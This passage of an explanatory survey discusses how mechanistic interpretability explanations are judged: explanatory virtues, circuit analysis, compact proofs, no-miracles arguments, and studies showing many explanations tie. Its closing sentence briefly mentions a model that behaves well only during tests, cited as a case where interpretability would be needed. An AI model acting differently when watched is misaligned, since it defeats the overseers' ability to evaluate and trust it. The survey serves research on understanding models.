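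They give circuits the top mark for accuracy and consistency, the middle mark for simplicity, and the lowest for unification, fruitfulness and appeal to laws. The mark for fruitfulness is puzzling, because they also say that circuit analysis focuses on success under new interventions. Circuits get the lowest mark for appeal to laws because few general principles predict which circuits a network will contain.

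On unification, they complain that researchers study circuits one at a time. If two related tasks use some of the same components, the usual methods don't favour an explanation that shows this. Networks do reuse parts, and researchers have documented components that related tasks share. There is also evidence that models use induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, for many tasks. The rubric's middle mark is for methods that could recognise some unification but typically don't, which seems a fairer description of circuit analysis.

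Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that studying circuits separately can make one mechanism look like several. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit-finding method three times per condition on five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

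The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different, but this wasn't good evidence that the models handle rare tokens in a special way. Connections that appeared only in one frequency band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations could also be swapped between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues then trained small transformers on a task with two rules that did use different components, and the same tests detected the difference. They didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component, so it could still exist there.

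This supports the complaint about unification, since one core explains what would otherwise need five accounts. It also casts doubt on the top marks for consistency and accuracy. Repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, which better fits the rubric's middle mark for consistency. Many researchers test a circuit's accuracy by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, even those the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

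### Compact proofs

Compact proofs are based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee something about its performance without trying every input. A researcher writes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The verifier must compute a valid bound without assuming that the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation should only make the bound weak.

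A verifier that always returns 0 is valid and requires no computation, but it is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, and realistic networks have far too many inputs for this. This brute-force method corresponds to the full trace of the network's arithmetic, an explanation that is perfectly accurate but barely simple. A good explanation should allow a tighter bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the amount of computation needed for checking as a measure of simplicity. This differs from description length because a short explanation can take a long time to check.

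The dispute over group multiplication is the best demonstration. The networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row is always equivalent to applying a single permutation. The network takes two permutations as input and outputs the combined one, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and converts the product back into a permutation. On this account, the trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case of the same algorithm. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in 2024 and concluded that it instead works out the answer from the cosets its inputs belong to. A coset here is a family of permutations,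 such as "all those that move object 1 to position 3".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The network does use matrices, but it applies them to a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one per object, just as four objects would give the corners of a tetrahedron. This also explains the cosets, because the permutations that carry one given point to another form a coset.

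The shuffling explains how the network finds the right answer. Take inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, and let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. If z is correct, g leaves every object where it is. The candidate's score is

−Σ b·(gb′) × ReLU(a·b − a·b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of points b and b′, a is a fixed vector that the network has learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Pairs in which b and b′ are the same point contribute nothing, because their ReLU factor is 0. At a suitable scale, the product of a point with itself is 4/5 and its product with any other point is −1/5. For the correct answer, g moves nothing, so every remaining product is −1/5, and the minus sign in front turns these into positive contributions. A wrong answer moves some points onto others, which changes some of the products to 4/5 and lowers the score. A trained network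 adds together several circuits of roughly this form.

To test this account, Wu and colleagues built a verifier that constructs an idealised network from the explanation. The verifier calculates how far the correct answer leads the runner-up in the idealised network, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must also be right. For networks trained on permutations of five objects, the verifier ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not use either of the two earlier accounts to get a useful bound with less computation than brute force.

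So the proofs support the new account by a standard that doesn't depend on taste. But they are better at confirming an explanation than at refuting one. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but the verifier's estimates too crude to show it. The proofs don't rule out the earlier accounts either. Wu and colleagues turned those accounts into proofs while arguing for a rival explanation, and somebody else might find a better way to do it.

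Crude estimates are also the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) give an example of a proof that requires the largest difference within any row of a product of several matrices. Multiplying the matrices out gives the exact answer, about 1.8. A method that needs less computation works through the matrices one at a time, but it gives a bound of about 97, which is far too loose to be useful. In a network with many layers, errors have many more chances to multiply like this.

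Researchers have produced compact proofs for small networks that find the largest of four numbers, add in modular arithmetic or combine permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that, as of May 2025, nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where many concepts share the same activations and add noise. Jaburi and three colleagues were then trying to get around this by fine-tuning a network until it matches its interpretation. That should make the proof easier, but the explanation would be of the altered network, which might not work the same way as the original.

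## Do the virtues lead to the true explanation, and how have researchers responded?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanatory virtues, which they take to indicate truth, from explanatory *values*, the qualities researchers prize. They want the two to match. If short explanations are no more likely to be true than long ones, shortness is only a value. They refer readers to Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) on the link between virtues and truth, and don't argue for it in any detail themselves.

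Schindler holds that virtues affect what people may justifiably believe, not only which theories are good to work with. He argues that a theory is probably true if it has all the standard virtues and many scientists have embraced it, since it would be a strange coincidence for a false theory to have them all. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 in 1,000 candidate theories is true, and that each of Kuhn's five virtues is four times as common among true theories as among false ones. A theory with one virtue is still very unlikely to be true, but having all five multiplies the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes the theory about as likely to be true as false.

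The multiplication only works if the virtues are independent, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that many of those in the framework are not. For instance, hardness to vary is accuracy minus complexity, so an explanation's score on it follows from its scores on the other two.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen rejected any link between explanatory virtues and truth. Under his view, constructive empiricism, accepting a theory only requires believing that it is right about what people can observe. Simplicity and other virtues that go beyond this are practical reasons for using a theory, not reasons for believing it. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) applies this view to explanations of AI systems. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, a researcher may choose the more useful one, but the choice has no bearing on which is true.

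The dispute is narrower for neural networks than for physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts inside a network to subatomic particles, which researchers must posit because they can't see them. But they stress that researchers can read every activation exactly and change any of them. A follower of van Fraassen could therefore believe everything an explanation implies about activations and interventions, which is most of what a mechanistic explanation is for. The virtues matter mainly because researchers never run every possible test.

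Another difficulty, raised by Kuhn, is that scientists can agree on the criteria and still choose different theories, because the criteria conflict and each scientist weighs them differently. In the sixteenth century, consistency with accepted physics favoured Ptolemy's astronomy, while Copernicus had a simpler account of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Schindler's argument concerns theories that have all the virtues, so it is little help in such cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that make the best available trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but several explanations can meet that standard.

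### The double no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue more directly that researchers can discover what a network is really doing. They twice apply the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument. According to Putnam, scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true.

1. A trained network is like a theory, since it condenses data and makes predictions about new cases. Its success would be miraculous unless its internal structure roughly matched real structure in the world. So there is something inside the network to find.
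2. A researcher's explanation is like a theory of the network. Suppose it predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations represent what the explanation claims. It would then be miraculous if the explanation weren't close to the network's ur-explanation.

Step 1 has some independent support. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024), Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel examined the protein-folding system AlphaFold2 and concluded that if Putnam's argument is sound, a version for AI is sound too. It is far from certain that Putnam's argument is sound. The abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, also previews two doubts about the AI version and a replacement based on a weaker notion, "quasi-representation".

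The main objection to no-miracles arguments is that they ignore base rates. *The probabilistic no-miracle argument* (Dieks, 2024) discusses this weakness. Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidate explanations of a network is true, the true one always passes a test, and false ones pass 5% of the time. Among 1,000 candidates, the true one and about 50 false ones will pass. An explanation that passes therefore has only about a 2% chance of being true, even though any particular false explanation is unlikely to pass.

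Ayonrinde and Jaburi are aware of the problem and cite a Bayesian version of the argument, by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that avoids it by taking into account how often theories in a field succeed. If half of all candidates passed the test above, luck couldn't explain that rate, and about 47% of the candidates would have to be true. To apply this to interpretability, researchers would need to keep count of failed explanations and know how often false ones pass.

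### Counting the rivals

In very small networks, researchers can count the explanations that pass. Méloux and colleagues found that 85 circuits in their XOR network computed XOR perfectly when run alone. Each circuit allowed an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, and accepts only if both checks succeed. The other checks for "1, then 0" and for "0, then 1", and accepts either. They found 159 ways to map these algorithms onto the network's neurons such that every intervention had exactly the predicted effect.

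The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the densest circuits to save time, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits there. These networks are still far from language models, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

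These results undermine step 2 of the double argument. In the XOR network, a wrong explanation can pass without a miracle, because at most a few of the thousands that pass can be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter, since an explanation must predict the activations at every layer, while many of these explanations ignore some of the neurons. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that researchers should give a causal justification for whatever they leave out. Nobody has shown that such a standard would leave only one explanation. The double argument also doesn't establish that ur-explanations are unique. Success shows at most that a network contains real structure, and there may be several good ways to describe it.

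Simplicity didn't settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues report that no preference for sparser circuits could single out one explanation, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different account because it has one more node. On a Bayesian score, an extra node carries a penalty of a few bits, which is a reason to favour the smaller circuit slightly but not to dismiss the larger one.

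### Dead salmon and tied explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers have used SAEs, circuit searches and several other methods to produce plausible explanations of these networks.

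The paper adds experiments with probes (classifiers trained on activations). Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. Probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and probes on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer. A random network still passes along information about the words it receives, which a probe can use. But when probes predicted the location of places from their names, those on the last layers of a trained Pythia model did clearly better than those on layers with random weights.

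A random baseline can show that an explanation describes something that isn't there, but it can't show which of several explanations is right when they all fit a trained network. The paper responds to Ayonrinde and Jaburi by accepting that virtues are a legitimate way to narrow the candidates, either by excluding some in advance or by giving some a higher prior probability. But it argues that virtues don't always leave only one explanation, and it gives a small example.

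A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. A candidate circuit can contain A, B, both or neither, and the researcher fixes any unit outside the circuit at 0. The table gives the output of the network and of each circuit:

| | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
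| The network | Y = X | 1 | 1 |
| Both units | Y = X | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | Y = X | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Y = X | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | Y = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs: A alone, B alone, and both units together. A preference for small circuits rules out only the last. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two units alike, including any measure of simplicity, must give the remaining two circuits the same score.

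Interventions can tell these circuits apart. When the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in both tests. In this case, preferring small circuits was worse than leaving a tie, because it had excluded the correct circuit before the interventions were run.

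Researchers can already detect the error in this example with the completeness criterion for circuits, so the example is less damaging to circuit research than it may look. Deleting A from the circuit that contains only A leaves nothing, so the output is always 0, but when A is deleted from the network, B still copies the input. The circuit is incomplete because it and the network behave differently after the same deletion.

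Whether such a tie matters depends on how people want to use the explanation. Either small circuit predicts the output well enough on ordinary inputs. But if an engineer believes that A alone produces the behaviour and deletes A to stop it, the behaviour will continue. Real models have this kind of redundancy, such as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations when the evidence can't separate them, which in this example means saying that either pathway is sufficient.

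Unification might help choose between some explanations that simplicity can't separate. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, but not significantly after that. The fall is plausibly because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for alternatives. This is encouraging, but the extra tasks changed the networks themselves. Preferring one explanation that covers several tasks in the same network is different, and can mislead. Suppose the miniature network had a second output that depended only on B. Explaining both outputs with B would be more unified than explaining the first with A and the second with B. Unification would then favour B alone over A alone, although the network still uses both units to compute Y.

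Testing candidate explanations against more evidence is safer than judging them by more virtues. If at least one candidate answers every question about the network correctly, further questions can only rule out candidates that answer wrongly. In a large network, however, it is hard to know what to ask, because a redundant pathway may become active only in certain contexts.

### How much do analysts' choices matter?

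Researchers can check how often reasonable analysts would disagree about a language model, even though nobody can list every explanation of it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the task of predicting "Mary" after "John gave a drink to". The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if another competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

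Mahale ran one circuit-finding library with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The settings included how to switch parts off, how to score a circuit and how to word the prompts. Just under half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was a widely spread circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the results), while 28.5% were a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the scoring method, the most influential setting, only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%.

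Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. For random circuits of the same sizes it was 38.2%, so the discovered circuits carry some information, though not much more than random ones by this measure.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found when they varied the input data instead of the analysis. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same examples, but they did so barely more often than chance would predict. This is evidence against a shared mechanism. However, the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, which means many were poor explanations, and anyone who ranked the circuits by accuracy and simplicity would discard a lot of them.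 The 73.2% figure describes what the tools produce before such a ranking, and it is unclear how much disagreement would remain afterwards. The study also covers only one model and one task.

### Reception and rival standards

Other researchers have taken up parts of the framework, but there is little sign that they use it as a whole. Gauderis and colleagues adopted and refined its definition of explanatory faithfulness, but Ayonrinde is one of them, so this isn't independent uptake. They look for the least complex explanation that meets a chosen standard of faithfulness, rather than adding faithfulness and complexity into one score. They can set a strict standard because researchers have access to the whole network and don't have to allow for noisy measurements.

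Gauderis and colleagues also divide complexity into two kinds. The first is the complexity of describing a network's parts and wiring, which a computer can estimate. The second is the complexity of relating those parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Restructuring a network helps only if it reduces the first by at least as much as it increases the second. This distinction makes the virtue of simplicity more precise, though the second kind of complexity remains hard to measure.

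*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the most substantial outside response, and it accepts the virtues only as aids for choosing between explanations. No independent team appears to have used Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric to grade a method or to choose between two explanations. Researchers have shown more interest in the broader question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues for lasting collaboration with philosophers, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on neuroscience to propose five principles for inferring mechanisms from observations.

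One alternative to the virtues is an audit checklist. Barez and colleagues propose to evaluate findings on five dimensions:

- whether a method credits the right components with the behaviour
- how much of the behaviour the components account for
- whether the finding survives changes such as new random seeds or reworded inputs
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
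- whether people can understand and use the explanation

Most of these dimensions come with measurements that another team could repeat, which is an advantage over a rubric that relies on the grader's judgment. But the list doesn't include simplicity, unification or general laws as separate dimensions. A full trace of a network's arithmetic could do well on the first four dimensions, so only human understanding could rule it out.

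Mahale proposes a stricter rule for regulators: accept a claim only if a large share of defensible analyses, such as 80%, lead to it. The most common claim about GPT-2 small, at 41.1%, would fail. A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is correct, but a claim that passes could still be false, since all the analyses could share a mistake.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team picks a problem that matters for safety, chooses a task with a measurable result to stand in for it, and checks whether an interpretability method beats simpler ones such as prompting. This approach avoids the argument over whether explanations are true and lets researchers quickly drop methods that don't help.

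Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value usefulness, but they count it as a form of fruitfulness and so as a sign of truth. However, a probe on a random copy of BERT could be useful for sorting film reviews while revealing nothing that a network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends random baselines for tests of usefulness too. The trigonometric account of modular addition, in contrast, is one of the best-supported explanations in the field but has little practical use, since nobody needs a neural network to add numbers modulo 113. The pragmatic test is also limited to tasks on which researchers can check the result. It would be hard to apply to a model that behaves well only during tests, even though people would badly want to know what such a model is computing.
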